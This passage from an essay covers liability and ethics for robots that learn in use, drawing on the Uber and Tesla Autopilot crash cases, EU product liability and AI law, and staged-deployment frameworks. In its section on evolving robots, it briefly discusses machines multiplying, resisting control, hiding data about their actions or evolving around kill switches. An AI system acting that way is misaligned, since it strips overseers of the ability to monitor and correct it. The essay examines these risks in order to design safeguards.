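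People had made these decisions in advance, and the car had not learned any of them. All of Uber's Volvo test cars ran the same version of the software, which would hardly have been possible if each car had been changing its own policy. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep a record of an object's past positions and to brake to soften a collision. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told investigators the new version would have started braking for Herzberg more than four seconds before the impact.

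The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. She was streaming a television show on her phone, and looked down about six seconds before the crash and up again about one second before it. The NTSB thought an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the impact. It also listed contributing factors: Uber had assessed the risks badly and supervised its operators poorly, Herzberg had crossed away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's transport department had done too little to oversee such tests. The NTSB does not assign blame, and US law bars its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

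Prosecutors had to decide whom to charge. Sheila Polk, the attorney for a neighbouring county, reviewed the case because the local prosecutor had previously worked with Uber. In a one-page letter, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" and gave no reasons. Uber settled with Herzberg's family, according to Meyer (2019). Polk also asked for an expert analysis of what Vasquez, the person in the driver's seat, should have seen. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, which carries at least a year in prison, ABC15 reported. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday (2023).

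### Blame and the nearest operator

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish had described this pattern before the Uber crash. She called it the moral crumple zone, a term Danaher cites. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision and protects the people inside, the human operator closest to an automated system can absorb blame and protect the people who built it. One of her examples is the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked the plane's speed sensors, and the autopilot suddenly disconnected, leaving control to pilots with little practice flying by hand at that altitude. Much of the public discussion was about the pilots' mistakes.

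Vasquez is a less sympathetic example than the pilots, because she was watching a show when her job was to watch the road. Elish's observation still applies, because it concerns where people stop looking for causes as well as whether the operator did anything wrong. The NTSB described long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a machine that usually works, so Uber could have expected it. The company had a camera pointing at the operator but rarely reviewed the recordings, and less than five months before the crash it had cut the operators in each car from two to one. It had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking without fully replacing it. Vasquez, who had made none of these decisions, was the only person a court punished.

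Criminal law encourages blaming an individual because prosecutors need a person whose offence they can prove beyond reasonable doubt. It is easier to prove that somebody was looking at a phone than that decisions about braking, made over a series of meetings, amounted to a crime. A civil jury can divide responsibility among several parties, as a Florida jury did in 2025.

### The verdict against Tesla

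On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62 miles per hour, above Autopilot's limit of 45 on that road. Then he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

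The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) summarises the pretrial evidence. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the SUV and a pedestrian, but it gave no audible warning and did not brake. McGee, the driver, admitted that driving safely was his job even with Autopilot on. In three months he had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving, after which he often pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and continued with Autopilot. Tesla had recorded this misuse but had done little to restrict him.

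The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot's design was defective because it worked on roads it was not meant for, did too little to make drivers pay attention, and did not brake for an obstacle outside its lane. They had some evidence that Tesla could have acted sooner, because the NTSB had recommended after an earlier fatal crash that carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. Tesla stated in its manual that Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers, was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the software let McGee use it on a two-lane country road.

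In August 2025 the jury assigned 67 per cent of the responsibility to McGee and 33 per cent to Tesla (The Express Tribune, 2025). It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $42.6 million, and ordered Tesla alone to pay another $200 million in punitive damages. McGee was not a defendant and will not pay his share under the verdict, but he had settled with the victims separately, according to Fortune (2025).

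In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee alone had caused the crash and that no car could have prevented it in 2019. It also warned that such verdicts would discourage companies from adding safety features, because any such feature may embolden a few reckless drivers. The argument about causation has some force, since one of the plaintiffs' experts had conceded that McGee might have been just as distracted without Autopilot, and drivers without it also run that stop sign. Judge Beth Bloom nevertheless upheld the verdict, finding that the evidence "more than supported" it, according to Claims Journal (2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reported that in July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked a federal appeals court to overturn the award, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. Under that limit,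 Tesla would owe about $170 million in total.

Juries do not explain their verdicts, but Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) infers that this jury accepted the plaintiffs' main theories about the design. If so, it held Tesla responsible for leaving out limits on when the software could be used. Limits that prevented the software from steering on that road, or locked out a driver after his twentieth strikeout, would have worked even though nobody at Tesla could have predicted that McGee would drop his phone at that junction. A speed limit on a robot dog likewise does not depend on predicting a particular accident.

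### No known case of a robot that learned in use

These records contain no evidence that either car was learning in use. According to the court's order, Tesla improved Autopilot with data from its customers, but this means the company learned from its fleet and sent out updates, so it controlled what changed.

There seems to be no documented case of a robot that changed its own policy in use and injured someone as a result. *When a Robot Kicks a Child* (Nisevic and Ge, 2026) discusses an incident rather like the one with the robot dog. In June 2026, a humanoid robot performing martial arts at a public demonstration kicked a young child standing nearby. The child was not seriously hurt, and nobody seems to have reported that the robot was learning at the time. The Robot Report describes a lawsuit over the death of Wanda Holbrook, who was repairing robots in an American factory when one crushed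 her head. Her husband sued five companies that had helped to design, build or install the robot, and all five replied that the negligence was hers. The case is a good example of Elish's pattern, but not of a robot that learned in use.

Few people live with such robots, so the lack of cases does not show that the robots are safe. A case might also go unnoticed, because police who attend an accident at home would not normally ask whether a robot's policy had recently changed, and a private settlement could keep the answer out of the public record. Matthias's claim about the law has therefore not yet been tested in court, but it can be checked against the laws, some of which now deal explicitly with machines that learn.

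### Trainers and electronic persons

In February 2017 the European Parliament came close to agreeing with Matthias. In a non-binding resolution that asked the European Commission to propose new rules, it said that existing law would not be enough for robots whose ability to learn made them partly unpredictable.

The Parliament suggested giving a robot's trainer a share of the responsibility that would grow with the length of the training and the robot's ability to learn. It added that courts should not confuse skills that come from training with skills the robot acquired by itself. This makes sense for a family that clapped whenever its robot dog ran, but it doesn't settle who is responsible for the dog that galloped to save its battery, because nobody had trained it to. Oddly, the trainer's share would also be larger for a robot that is better at learning by itself, even though its skills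 depend less on the trainer.

The European Parliament also suggested giving the most sophisticated robots a legal status in the long run, as "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they caused. It suggested compulsory insurance and a compensation fund too, neither of which required the new status. In April 2018 more than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics objected to the status in an open letter, arguing that the Parliament had overestimated what robots could do. They said a robot's legal personality could not be modelled on a human being's, because the robot would then have human rights, such as a right to pay. They also rejected the model of a company, because a company has people who direct it. Joanna Bryson and two legal scholars, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant, had already raised the more practical objection that people could use such robots to shield themselves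 from liability.

The Commission never proposed electronic persons, and in October 2020 the Parliament itself said that AI systems did not need legal personality. European law has instead placed more duties on manufacturers.

### Safety rules for machines that change

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates learning machines before anyone gets hurt. It has strict rules for systems that it classes as high-risk, including AI that serves as a safety component in a product such as a lift, a toy or a machine, if the law requires an outside body to assess that product. The rules were due to apply to such products from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them by up to a year.

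The Act requires makers of high-risk systems that continue to learn to eliminate the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence what it learns from later, or to reduce that risk as far as possible. Suppose a lifting robot in a care home pulls a little too hard and the residents tense up. If the robot treats their tension as a sign that they want more help, it may learn to pull even harder.

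The Act also requires a new assessment when a high-risk system changes substantially, since earlier tests may be out of date. Changes that a system makes as it continues to learn are exempt if the maker described them in advance and the original assessment covered them. For example, Sony could state that a robot dog may adopt any gait below half a metre per second. A gallop at two metres per second would fall outside that description, so the robot might need a new assessment, which no family could carry out. The Act therefore does not excuse a maker who cannot say how its machine will change, and gives that maker a reason to limit the changes or send them out itself as tested updates.

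The Act requires the maker to reduce risks until the residual risk, the potential for harm that remains after safety measures, is "judged to be acceptable". The maker makes this judgement first, and the Act sets no numerical limit for it.

The Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, is more specific about movement. It covers machines with "self-evolving behaviour". The maker's risk assessment must include hazards that could be foreseen, at the time of sale, from the way the machine was intended to evolve. The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. A warehouse robot, for example, may learn new ways to stack boxes as long as it stays within its defined area. The regulation matters less for the robot dog because it excludes many electrical household appliances and gives way to more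 specific laws, such as those on toys. Still, it shows that legislators can require control over a machine without requiring anyone to predict its movements.

### The galloping robot under the Product Liability Directive

Suppose Sony starts selling the advanced robot dog in Europe in 2027, and one learns to gallop in a family's apartment and breaks a boy's arm. The boy could claim compensation under the EU's Product Liability Directive of 2024, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A 1985 directive still covers earlier products. Both impose strict liability, so the boy's lawyers would not have to show that any engineer was careless.

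They would first have to show that the law covers the robot and the injury. This would be easy, because the new directive counts software as a product and lets anyone who suffers an injury claim, whether or not they bought the product. Most of Matthias's other cases would fail this test. The executive who missed his meeting suffered a purely financial loss, which the directive does not cover, and the Mars vehicle hurt nobody when it fell into a hole. A patient wrongly diagnosed with cancer could claim only if the diagnosis had damaged her health, which includes medically recognised psychological harm.

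The lawyers would then have to show that the robot was defective, meaning it lacked the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's foreseeable use, the needs of the people it is meant for, and the effect of any ability to keep learning after it goes on sale. According to a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before a directive's articles, a manufacturer who designs a product with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm.

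The articles make Sony liable only if the robot was defective. Read alone, the recital seems to cover any harm that a surprising movement causes, but recitals only help courts interpret the articles. If the robot had bumped gently into the boy and he had sat down hard, a court might say that people expect this from a toy that moves. But people are surely entitled to expect that a toy will not run into a toddler fast enough to break his arm.

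A printed warning would not necessarily protect Sony. The manual is relevant, but under another recital, warnings alone cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

Next, the lawyers would have to connect the defect to the injury. If the defect is excessive speed, they would need to show that the boy would have been unharmed, or less badly hurt, had the robot been walking. The evidence is probably in the robot's records, which Sony may hold. If the boy's claim is plausible, the court can order Sony to disclose relevant evidence, and if Sony doesn't, the court must presume that the robot was defective. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if the lawyers show that it is likely but excessively difficult to prove because of technical complexity. Sony may try to rebut any of these presumptions.

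Sony's most obvious defence, which comes from Matthias, is that the robot did not gallop when it left the factory. The directive allows a manufacturer to escape liability if the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market. The lawyers can reply that the real defect was a learning procedure with no speed limit, which was in the robot from the start. They can also reply that this defence does not apply when the defect comes from software the manufacturer still controls, and a manufacturer that can still send updates has such control. The second reply would fail if Sony could no longer update the robot, but the first would still be available.

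Sony could also use the state-of-knowledge defence, under which a manufacturer is not liable if scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect while the product was under its control. This is the closest the directive comes to Matthias's argument, but the test is strict. It depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, not on what Sony's own engineers knew. Sony would have to show that nobody could have discovered the defect, which is much harder than showing that nobody predicted this particular gallop. Sony's laboratory had published experiments in which AIBO developed new ways of moving, so the defence would probably fail.

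The defence might work better in the case of the kitchen robot that unplugged the refrigerator that held the insulin. Sony's successors could argue that no test known at the time would have revealed that danger. The lawyers would reply that the defect was the robot's freedom to practise new skills unsupervised, which anyone could have discovered by reading the design. The recital about unexpected behaviour supports the lawyers' argument, while the defence supports the manufacturer's, and no court has yet had to reconcile them. The directive also lets countries keep existing rules that remove this defence, and introduce new ones within limits. Finland and Luxembourg did not allow the defence under the old directive.

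Finally, Sony might blame the parents, who had watched the dog gallop every evening for a week. A court may reduce compensation because of the injured person's own fault, but not because somebody else contributed to the accident. Sony would have to pay the boy in full and could then try to recover some of the money from his parents under national law.

Learning can extend the period of liability. A claim normally expires ten years after the product went on the market. But if continuous learning substantially changes the product, another recital treats it as newly on the market from the time of the change, and the ten years begin again.

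### How American law differs

The United States has no single law like the directive. Each state has its own rules on product liability, and courts usually distinguish defects in manufacture, design and warnings. The Robot Report points out that manufacturing defects depend on the product's condition at the time of sale, which could be a problem for someone injured by a machine that learned later. This would not matter much for the robot dog, because it left the factory as Sony intended. The boy's lawyers would instead attack the design, which already lacked a speed limit on the day of sale.

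Florida courts use two tests for a defective design, and Tesla discussed both in its motion. Under the first, a design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in a foreseeable use. The second weighs the design's risks against its usefulness. Sony would do badly on the second test, since a speed limit would cost almost nothing to add and a toy does not need to run.

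Tesla argued that no other car in 2019 had all the features its critics wanted. Such comparisons can help a manufacturer in Florida, but they would not be enough under the European state-of-knowledge defence. That defence depends on what people could have known, and a whole industry can know about a danger and ignore it.

Shares of responsibility also have different legal effects. Tesla owes only its 33 per cent of the compensation, whereas Sony would owe the boy full compensation under the European directive even if his parents were mostly responsible. Marquette University Law School notes that if a driver had sued Tesla and the jury had divided responsibility in the same way, the driver would have received nothing in most states because of their own share of responsibility.

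### What a payment leaves open

Matthias was largely wrong about compensation. Strict liability for defective products existed before his paper, and legislators needed only to amend it to cover robots that learn new behaviour in use. Some victims will still go uncompensated, such as people with purely financial losses or those whose claims are defeated by a state-of-knowledge defence. Legislators chose these limits and could change them.

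As with Marino and Tamburrini's producers, having to pay compensation does not show that anyone did wrong. A court could order Sony to compensate the boy after finding only that the robot was less safe than people may expect.

Punitive damages come closer to a judgement of blame than compensatory damages do. Tesla's motion quotes Florida case law under which they require egregious wrongdoing and a disregard for human life comparable to manslaughter. On that standard, the $200 million in punitive damages implies that Tesla behaved terribly, which is much harder to establish than that its product was partly responsible for a death, the basis for the $42.6 million in compensatory damages. Earlier in 2025, a Florida appeals court had refused to allow punitive damages against Tesla in another Autopilot case, on evidence that Tesla calls materially identical.

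The European directive does not provide for punitive damages, so a court can decide a claim under it without settling that dispute. Victims who want a court to find that someone was careless have to rely on national laws about fault. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault easier to prove when AI causes harm, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

A claim for compensation can still help establish blame by bringing out evidence, but an early settlement can prevent that. If Sony had to disclose its design records, the family might learn that an engineer had asked for a speed limit and a manager had refused, or that a careful team had tested the robot around children for a year. The plaintiffs in the Florida case offered to settle for $60 million before the trial, according to Fortune. If Tesla had agreed, no jury would have heard about McGee's 23 strikeouts. Sony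 could offer the boy's parents a generous settlement in the first week. They would have the money for his treatment but might never find out who decided not to limit the robot's speed.

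## Conditions for letting a robot learn among people

Even if the boy's parents never find out who decided against a speed limit, they can ask whether anyone should have let the robot learn in a home with a small child. Families whose robot dogs have never hurt anybody could ask the same question.

### Unwitting test subjects

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethics of Self-learning Robots*, Vallor and Bekey (2017) write that a self-driving car that learns from its mistakes has most to learn on real roads, among potholes, loose dogs and drunk drivers. Tesla's customers choose to take part in this learning, but pedestrians and other drivers do not. Vallor and Bekey ask whether it is ethical to make these people "unwitting test subjects", and whether the company should compensate them or safer roads in ten or twenty years would be enough compensation.

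A utilitarian, who judges actions by their effect on everyone's welfare, may accept endangering a few people now if doing so saves many later. A follower of Immanuel Kant, who held that nobody may use a person merely as a means, would call this fundamentally immoral.

Another of their examples is a robot medic that has trained in simulators and could improve by treating earthquake victims. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human medics make a serious mistake with 20 of every thousand patients, while the robot would make 30 such mistakes with its first thousand patients and only 5 with each thousand after that. Using the robot would then cause ten extra mistakes among the first thousand patients and prevent fifteen in every later thousand. A utilitarian would approve, while a Kantian would object that the first patients are harmed for the benefit of others.

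Vallor and Bekey suggest that, ideally, developers would release a learning machine only when it fails markedly less often in controlled tests than the average human at the same task. This removes much of the conflict. If the robot made only 10 mistakes per thousand from the start, every patient would have better odds with it than with a human medic, and nobody would be sacrificed for later patients. A Kantian could still object that nobody had asked for the patients' consent.

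However, a robot can make fewer mistakes than the average human and still expose people to unnecessary risk by learning. It might make 10 mistakes per thousand with learning switched off, but 12 while it experiments and 5 once it has learned. Early patients would then suffer two extra mistakes per thousand for the benefit of later patients, which raises the earlier disagreement again on a smaller scale. Developers should therefore compare a robot that learns in use with a fixed version of itself as well as with a person.

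Refusing to use learning machines also has a downside, as Vallor and Bekey stress, because human error does great harm in driving and medicine. Little is lost by refusing a toy like the robot dog, but a kitchen robot that lets a frail person keep living at home is harder to refuse.

### New technology as a social experiment

Van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, would call the sale of robots that learn in use a social experiment, even if nobody intended one. He counts a technology as experimental when people have used it too little to judge its risks and benefits from experience. A bridge of a familiar design is not experimental. Nuclear power is partly experimental, because people have run reactors for more than fifty years but have little experience of storing the waste, which must be kept safe for up to ten thousand years. A robot that learns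 in use may remain experimental for unusually long, because its behaviour keeps changing.

Van de Poel starts from a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't know what its effects will be. By the time they know, so many people depend on it that it is hard to change. Better forecasting helps only partly, because some effects will still be surprising. Van de Poel therefore recommends introducing the technology gradually, watching what happens, and using the results to improve it.

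Informed consent is the usual safeguard for people in medical experiments, but Van de Poel finds it a poor fit for new technology. If everyone a technology might affect had to agree, one person could block it, however much others would benefit. People also cannot give informed consent to risks that nobody knows about yet.

He derives sixteen conditions from the broader principles behind medical ethics (avoiding harm, doing good, respecting autonomy and being just). Seven are about avoiding harm. The people in charge should first learn what they can by other means, such as laboratory tests. They should then monitor the experiment, contain the harm, expand slowly, and be able and willing to stop. They should also keep the set-up flexible and avoid weakening society's ability to cope with surprises. It must be reasonable to expect some social benefit, and everyone involved must know who is responsible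 for what. The people exposed should be informed, have some influence over the experiment and be able to withdraw, and a democratically legitimate body should approve it. Vulnerable people need extra protection unless they are left out of the experiment or particularly benefit from it. Risks and benefits should be fairly distributed, and harm should be reversible or at least compensated.

A company that sold 10,000 robot dogs in one Christmas season, with no way to find out what they had learned, would violate several of these conditions. It could satisfy most of them by starting with fifty homes without small children. Withdrawal would still be a problem, because parents can switch the robot off but a toddler cannot, and a pedestrian can hardly withdraw from the street. *Prototype Ethics*, a thesis on testing technology in the real world, argues that such research needs ethical oversight,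 but that existing research norms cannot supply all the rules.

Often no one is obliged to apply even the existing norms. Scientists who study the residents of a "living laboratory" may have to satisfy a research ethics board, but Mollen (2023) points out that this requirement does not apply to researchers outside universities. A university might need a board's approval to lend ten learning robots to families, while a company could sell thousands without it if it obeyed product safety laws.

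Van de Poel says that his conditions are duties that stronger moral reasons can override, not a checklist, so people still have to argue about each case. *A Checklist for Deploying Robots in Public* (2026) now gives researchers who run studies with robots in public a checklist, refined through interviews with six experts and available as a list, a set of cards and a web tool. It can help careful researchers remember things, but a list cannot settle whether the benefits of a robot justify the risk to a child.

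### When the remaining risk is acceptable

Van Lier and colleagues build on van de Poel's idea in their framework for robots capable of open-ended learning. They argue that aligning such robots with human values can never fully succeed, though many researchers hope it will make them safe by ensuring that people would approve of even their unexpected actions. Somebody has to choose whose values count, the chosen values may conflict or change, and engineers may be unable to teach a robot all the exceptions. Even a robot closely aligned in most respects could learn something nobody would tolerate.

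They therefore ask when the remaining incidents are acceptable, and compare the problem to building a playground. Builders can't stop children from falling, but they can make serious injuries rare by limiting the height of the climbing frame, putting something soft underneath it and removing sharp edges.

On their account, residual risk is acceptable only if it meets three conditions. One is that the risk must be limited, which depends on how likely and how severe an injury is, how many people are exposed, how vulnerable they are, whether the harm can be undone, and whether small risks add up. A robot that often drops plastic cups may be acceptable, while one that very rarely starts a fire may not be.

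The risk must also be justified to the public. People may put up with a robot because they lack information or have no alternative, so their acceptance doesn't make the risk fair. A care home that saved money by exposing only its residents with dementia to a learning robot would fail this condition even if injuries were rare.

Finally, the judgement must be open to revision. Van Lier and colleagues mention playground equipment that now gets hot enough to burn children because summers have become warmer. The old safety assessment no longer holds, even though the equipment has not changed.

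### A kitchen robot in four stages

Van Lier and colleagues want a robot to pass through four stages before and during its use at home. They do not prescribe particular tests, so the evidence in this example is only illustrative. Suppose a company has built a kitchen robot with one arm, a friendly face and the ability to practise new skills between chores.

In the system stage, the developers make the robot reliable and check that its appearance does not mislead people. This robot has painted eyes, but its cameras are on its wrist. A guest standing in front of its face would think it had seen her. The company should remove the eyes, put cameras behind them, or at least show users where the robot is looking. The developers must also disclose what they don't know, for example that they have never tested the robot near a crawling baby. If the arm keeps moving after a tester covers the cameras,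 the robot stays in the laboratory. If further tests, stronger safeguards or narrower conditions of use cannot credibly limit the danger, the developers should not release the robot.

In the context stage, a group of people who know the robot's intended surroundings reads the developers' documents and lists what could go wrong. For a kitchen, the group might include a home-care nurse, a fire officer and a parent. The nurse might ask what happens if the robot unplugs a refrigerator containing insulin. The group can accept the risk, refuse it, or say what would have to change first.

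One possible change is to adapt the kitchen, for instance by covering the plugs. Van Lier and colleagues would allow this only if the job is valuable and the robot is the preferred way to do it, because adapting a place to a robot can burden the people who use that place. Otherwise the robot goes back to the system stage until it reliably leaves plugs alone. The group could also refuse to allow the robot in homes with crawling babies and reconsider when better tests are available.

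In the normative stage, the robot begins to learn among people in an organisation that can supervise it. The company might choose the shared kitchen of a housing complex for older people. The robot could work there at night with an engineer present, then alongside the staff, and only later among the residents. It might learn to leave clean pans by the door, which suits the cook but blocks a resident's wheelchair. Staff would train it out of this habit. If the habit kept coming back, or near misses increased as the robot gained skills, they should stop the trial or return to an earlier step. This stage is meant to establish an "authorized envelope", a boundary around what the robot may learn in private homes.

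The individual stage begins when a family takes the robot home. Van Lier and colleagues propose rules like those for pets. Owners of specialised robots might need training and a licence, a team could remove a robot that malfunctions, and insurance could compensate anyone it hurts. People who misuse their robots could lose their licences. If one robot lifted the lid off a pan of boiling water, the team could take it away. If robots in several homes did the same, the fault would probably be in the envelope, and the company should stop all of them from learning until it had fixed the fault.

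This last step goes beyond the framework as drawn, which marks only one way back, from the context stage to the system stage. But van Lier and colleagues also require that people be able to update the envelope and reassess the risk, which would be pointless if no one could send a robot back after trouble at home.

A more serious gap is that they give no numbers. The staff of the shared kitchen need to know how many near misses are too many. Suppose the robot handles 20,000 objects there without hurting anyone. If 10,000 families then each had such a robot handle 50 objects a day, there could still be about 75 injuries a day, by the arithmetic used for the robot dog's trials. One expert group might call the kitchen trial a success and another a warning, and the framework gives no way to settle the disagreement.

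The law does not set the numbers either, since the AI Act leaves the first judgement to the maker. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology also deliberately leaves the tolerable level of risk to organisations, communities and regulators. Each group could still write down its own limits before a trial starts, even if no single number would suit both a bruised toe and a scald, as Van Lier and colleagues could object. A company that has spent years on a robot will be tempted to find whatever happened acceptable if it waits for the results before setting limits.

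Vallor and Bekey's comparison with humans could be a starting point. Safety researchers could estimate how often people get hurt when a family member tidies the kitchen, and the group could require the robot to do better by a stated margin. The comparison would not cover the robot's practice between chores, such as practising with drawers, because people do not usually practise these tasks.

### Unpredictable in predictable ways

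The first two stages are supposed to let people anticipate roughly what a robot might do. Van Lier and colleagues borrow the researcher Kate Darling's comparison of robots with animals. Dogs do not understand most human values and often surprise their owners, but van Lier and colleagues argue that people can live with them because animals "act unpredictably in a predictable manner". An animal's body, past experience and surroundings all limit what it can do.

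People can therefore make a robot safer without teaching it right from wrong. They can adjust their own behaviour and the robot's surroundings, as they do when they fence in a dog. But even rough predictions of the robot's behaviour may become wrong as it gains skills.

The robot's body is the most dependable guide to what it can do. If its arm reaches to 1.2 metres, a bottle on a shelf at 1.8 metres is safe until the robot learns to hook things down with a ladle. Past experience is less dependable, because skills combine. Once the robot has learned to pull one handle, it may be able to open the oven and the back door as well, even though nothing in the kitchen has changed.

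A dog's abilities also grow, but within a familiar range. If kitchen robots share a policy, one can acquire a skill overnight that another practised in a different city, which no dog can do. Comparing a learning robot to an animal therefore works well if the robot gets better at a few tasks, as most robots did in the experiments on learning in use, but badly if it keeps finding new tasks.

The envelope could make up for this, depending on whether it allows skills that nobody has seen before. Van Lier and colleagues describe it as a set of permissible behaviours, which suggests that the robot may learn only the behaviours in that set. They also say that the behaviours people phased out should form its boundaries, which suggests that the robot may learn anything not yet forbidden. Under the second rule, the robot could start hooking down bottles in the shared kitchen because nobody had seen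 it do so and forbidden it. The first rule would prevent this, but limiting the robot to what people have already approved would defeat much of the purpose of open-ended learning.

A compromise would be to let the robot propose new skills. It could practise hooking things down in a simulator and ask for permission, and the company could test the skill in the shared kitchen before adding it to the envelope. The family would have to wait, perhaps for weeks. The robot would also have to recognise when it was doing something new, so this arrangement has the same weakness as a ban on touching plugs.

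### Robots that evolve

The comparison with animals holds less well when the robots' bodies change too. *Robot Evolution* (Eiben, Ellers and colleagues, 2021) discusses robots that reproduce. A computer mixes or randomly changes the specifications of robots that work well, then sends the result to 3D printers and robot arms that build the offspring. In 2021 nearly all such evolution took place in simulators, though Eiben and colleagues expected the first physical systems to reproduce and evolve at least semi-autonomously within about a decade. The likely uses are in mines, nuclear plants and space rather than in kitchens.

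Eiben and colleagues call this second-order engineering, because people design the process that designs the robots. They see three dangers. The robots might multiply until they use up local resources. They might become good at their task in a harmful way, for instance by cutting up car tyres to get rubber. Or they might become so capable that they arrange people's lives, as parents do for a child. The first two dangers would not require great intelligence, and Eiben and colleagues think robots as clever as animals could do significant harm.

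Their main safeguard is to let robots reproduce only at a central facility. Its staff could limit the number built each day, test each new robot before releasing it, and shut the process down with a kill switch. They also suggest running simulations to forecast how the robots will evolve, and giving the robots goals that make them unlikely to resist control. Since those goals may change from one generation to the next, someone would have to check that each new robot still had them.

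Robots might also evolve ways around these controls. Eiben and colleagues think robots are very unlikely to learn to reproduce elsewhere, and more likely to stop sharing data about what they do. A compulsory recorder like an aircraft's black box would help, and Veruggio also wanted one. Users' feelings could also weaken the controls. Users might give extra power to a robot that happened to have big eyes and a pleasant voice, or be reluctant to switch it off, and so help it leave more offspring. Van Lier and colleagues would have designers remove eyes that cannot see, but selection could bring them back without any designer intending it.

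Eiben and colleagues judge whether people are still in control by two requirements from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven. The system must follow human interests, and its behaviour must be traceable to at least one person who understands both how it works and why it matters morally. Staff at a central facility could largely meet the first requirement by monitoring the robots. Eiben and colleagues concede that nobody yet understands robot evolution well enough to meet the second. They also find it unclear how far the designers can be responsible for effects that appear several generations later.

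A kitchen robot that learns in use keeps the same body, so it is easier to control than a robot that evolves. Some safeguards for evolving robots still apply to it. Each new policy can be tested before it reaches a home, much as newborn robots would be tested, and a company that trains all its robots centrally has something like a kill switch for their learning.

### Learning norms from the household

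Van Lier and colleagues want people to anticipate what a robot might do and prepare for it. Pianca and Santucci would have the robot learn for itself much of what is acceptable. Santucci co-wrote both papers, so the two proposals may be more complementary than they look.

Pianca and Santucci argue that interdependence with people makes autonomy possible for a social robot. They object to the common view that a robot becomes more autonomous as it becomes more independent of people. A robot in a home or hospital has to learn how people there expect it to behave, and it can do so only by dealing with them. It depends on them to teach it, while they depend on it for help.

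They would build in a few basic rules, such as not killing or harming people or animals, and let the robot learn the rest. They argue that no list of rules could be complete, because rules conflict, differ between cultures and often go unspoken until somebody breaks them. For example, a programmer would not think to include a rule against moving grandfather's newspaper before noon, but a robot could learn it within a week. A very long list would also turn the robot back into a predictable automatic machine.

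People would supervise the robot closely at first and gradually less, but would never stop entirely. Pianca and Santucci admit that such a robot can be "quite unpredictable" at the beginning. That is a good reason not to start its learning in a family's home, where children might be the first to experience its mistakes.

People can be bad teachers. Pianca and Santucci acknowledge that humans make mistakes, trust robots too much and sometimes mean to do harm, and so should not always make the final decision. They leave open how a robot should decide whom to believe. If a teenager regularly takes money from his grandmother's purse, a robot that learns from the household could conclude that this is how the family shares its money.

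A robot can also learn dangerous behavior from good teachers, because some of the norms that people teach by example are safe only for bodies like theirs. At dinner, for instance, everyone in a family may reach across the baby for the salt. A human arm is soft, and its owner notices the baby moving. A robot that copies them with a hard arm and slower reactions endangers the baby.

The normative stage offers some protection, because the robot learns from many people before it learns from one family, and the family can then teach it only what the envelope allows. One teenager would have little influence on what it learns. But organisations have bad habits too, and in an understaffed care home the robot might learn from everyone it meets to hurry residents through their meals. The residents would need a real say in what the robot learns, and someone outside the organisation should check the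 envelope before other people's robots inherit it.

### Knowing when it might be wrong

*Roadmap for Responsible Robotics*, by Fisher, Slavkovik and colleagues, reports on the discussions at a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany in September 2023. Araiza-Illan and colleagues wrote their roadmap after the seminar. It covers robots in general, but two of its ideas are especially useful for robots that learn.

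Araiza-Illan and colleagues define a robot's predictability as a match between what it does and what an observer expects, given the robot's goal. A guest in the kitchen needs to know where the robot's arm will be in two seconds, but not which skills it will have next year, which was Matthias's concern. They recommend simple solutions, such as having the robot announce what it will do next. This would work even for a skill the robot had learned that morning, as long as it then did what it had announced. They add that full predictability can be undesirable in public, where people might exploit it to bully a robot.

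The other idea is that a robot should be able to recognise when it is likely to be wrong. Araiza-Illan and colleagues compare two systems that tell a vehicle where it is. One is right 99 per cent of the time but never detects its errors, so it gives the vehicle a wrong position without warning 1 per cent of the time. The other is right only 90 per cent of the time but detects 99 per cent of its errors, so this happens only 0.1 per cent of the time. The second is safer, although they say the first would have a much better chance of publication at a top venue.

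The second system also has to stop or ask for help about a tenth of the time, which is tolerable in a kitchen but could be dangerous on a motorway. A robot that learns in use would have to keep both its skills and its self-assessment up to date. Its self-assessment would probably be least accurate for a skill it had just acquired, when a warning would be most valuable.

Michael Fisher, a computer scientist who helped organise the seminar, argued there that critical uses of robots need stronger verification than probabilistic estimates (Fisher and colleagues). For a robot whose policy keeps changing, this is a reason to rely more on fixed limits on speed and force than on a long record of trials without failures.

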